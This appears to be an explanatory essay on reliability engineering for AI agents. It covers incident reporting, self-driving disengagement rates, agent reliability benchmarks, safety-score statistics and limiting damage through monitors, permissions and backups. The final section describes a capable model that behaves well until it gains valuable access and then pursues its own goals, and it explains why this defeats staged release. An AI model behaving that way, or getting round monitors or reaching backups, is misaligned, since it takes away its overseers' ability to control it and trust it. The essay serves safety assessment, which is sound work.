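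Staged release works only if developers notice failures and record them properly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts established engineering practice for this purpose. The paper mainly sets out a programme for the field, in which every reliability claim must include a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use.

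Many established reliability methods apply to AI agents in a different form. An engineer might stress a pump with heat and an agent with corrupted memory, broken tools or hostile text. Repair may mean retraining the agent or tightening its permissions, and exposure may be measured in tool calls instead of hours. Pan and colleagues also separate failures by where they arise: in a component such as the model, in the agent's working loop, in conduct that exceeds its authority, or in the wider network and its governance. One deleted database could involve a wrong answer, a skipped check, a forbidden command and careless oversight, each of which needs a different repair.

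Bishop and colleagues recommend a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff log each failure with its severity, the version and the exposure, find the cause, fix it, and compare the failure rate before and after. Aviation has required incident reports for decades, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen throughout that time.

Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. If the coding agent's monitor blocked 20 destructive commands in a million tasks before a repair and 10 in the next million, the repair may have worked. But if the repair had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

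Pan and colleagues' new analysis shows how much exposure matters. They examined 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving cars under test in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, but also the lowest rate per mile:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
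| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo's monthly counts of vehicles leaving autonomous mode varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent and their rate changed steadily. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero, though Cruise and Pony AI had clearly improved. The extra variation might come from changes in routes or vehicles, so an analyst who attributed it all to chance could miss a cause she could investigate. Because leaving autonomous mode is not a crash, the rates are also weak evidence of how often crashes happen.

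No comparable record exists for AI agents. Pan and colleagues write that engineers can use collections of incident reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. Their paper is therefore useful to a developer mainly for deciding what to record.

### What researchers have measured in agents

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they assess with twelve measures. In laboratory tests, they applied these measures to 15 models released over about two years, running each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks five times.

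The models became much more accurate over this period but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Models often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most still performed well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on the assistant tasks it was no better a guide to which answers were wrong.

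The safety results matter most for the claim about destructive actions. Recent models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were minor, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

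The separate safety score is also an average. It equals one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An agent that destroyed a production database on one task in 1,000, and broke no other rule, would score 0.999. At 50,000 tasks a day, it would destroy 50 databases a day. The test is also far too small to support a claim that the violation rate is one in a million. A model with no violations in 130 customer-service runs could still have a violation rate of about 2%, or 11% if repeated runs of a task count as one trial.

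Such tests are better for ruling out agents that are plainly not ready. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, but only if a person checks its work.

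### Limiting the damage instead

If a developer cannot show that failures are rare enough, she can make them less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely dependable. Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restrict its authority as if it were untrusted. A separate program that the agent cannot alter should check each action, and irreversible actions should need a person's approval until the controls have proved reliable in use.

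Backups could make the claim about the coding agent hold, at least for lost data. Suppose that all 23 expected failures per million tasks destroy data, that restoring a backup works 99% of the time, and that there is a 1% chance that the agent can reach and destroy the backups too. The expected rate of permanent loss is then about 0.5 per million tasks, which meets the original target.

The evidence is also much easier to gather. About 300 restorations without a failure would support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, and an engineer can inspect the permissions that keep the agent away from the backups. But backups protect only against harm they can undo, so they would not help if the agent published customers' passwords.

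### Where the method needs changing and where it fails

A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks can't support a claim about attacks, because attackers reuse any prompt that works. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study. The developer can make a separate claim about how much skilled effort it takes to find a working attack, but that claim no longer holds once someone discovers a new method. She can also rely on limits that hold whatever the prompt, such as denying the system a permission.

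Rapid change is easier to accommodate. At 50,000 tasks a day, collecting 3.3 million tasks from live use takes 67 days, so a developer that replaces its model every 90 days can use the claim for only 23 days. A service with a million tasks a day could collect the same evidence in less than four days. A smaller developer can replay old requests in a test environment before release, choose a weaker target, or base more of its argument on permissions and backups that stay the same between versions. Pan and colleagues extend the rule to systems that modify themselves, treating each change as a repair that needs its own version number and independent tests. The method fails if changes come faster than anyone can test them.

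Tasks in a long agent run depend on one another, but the developer can often solve this by changing the unit she counts. Suppose the agent keeps notes throughout a project of 100 tasks and then starts afresh. The 3.3 million tasks without a failure make up 33,000 projects without a failure, from which she can infer that fewer than about one in 10,000 projects would have one. A rate of one failure per million independent tasks would imply roughly the same share, so her claim is only slightly weaker when stated per project.

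If she cannot find independent units, she can include her doubt about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* provide methods for this. An agent with one permanent memory across all its work is a harder case, because its whole history may count as a single trial.

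The method fails most seriously for a capable model that behaves differently when the stakes change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. If it would act on those goals only after gaining access to something valuable, staged release is falsely reassuring, because it depends on each stage resembling the last, and the stage that grants this access is different. The developer can treat the model as a new system with no record after every increase in access, but a cautious model could still behave well through the early tasks of each stage. For this kind of failure, she has to rely on evidence about the model's internal workings and training, or keep the model away from anything she could not accept losing.
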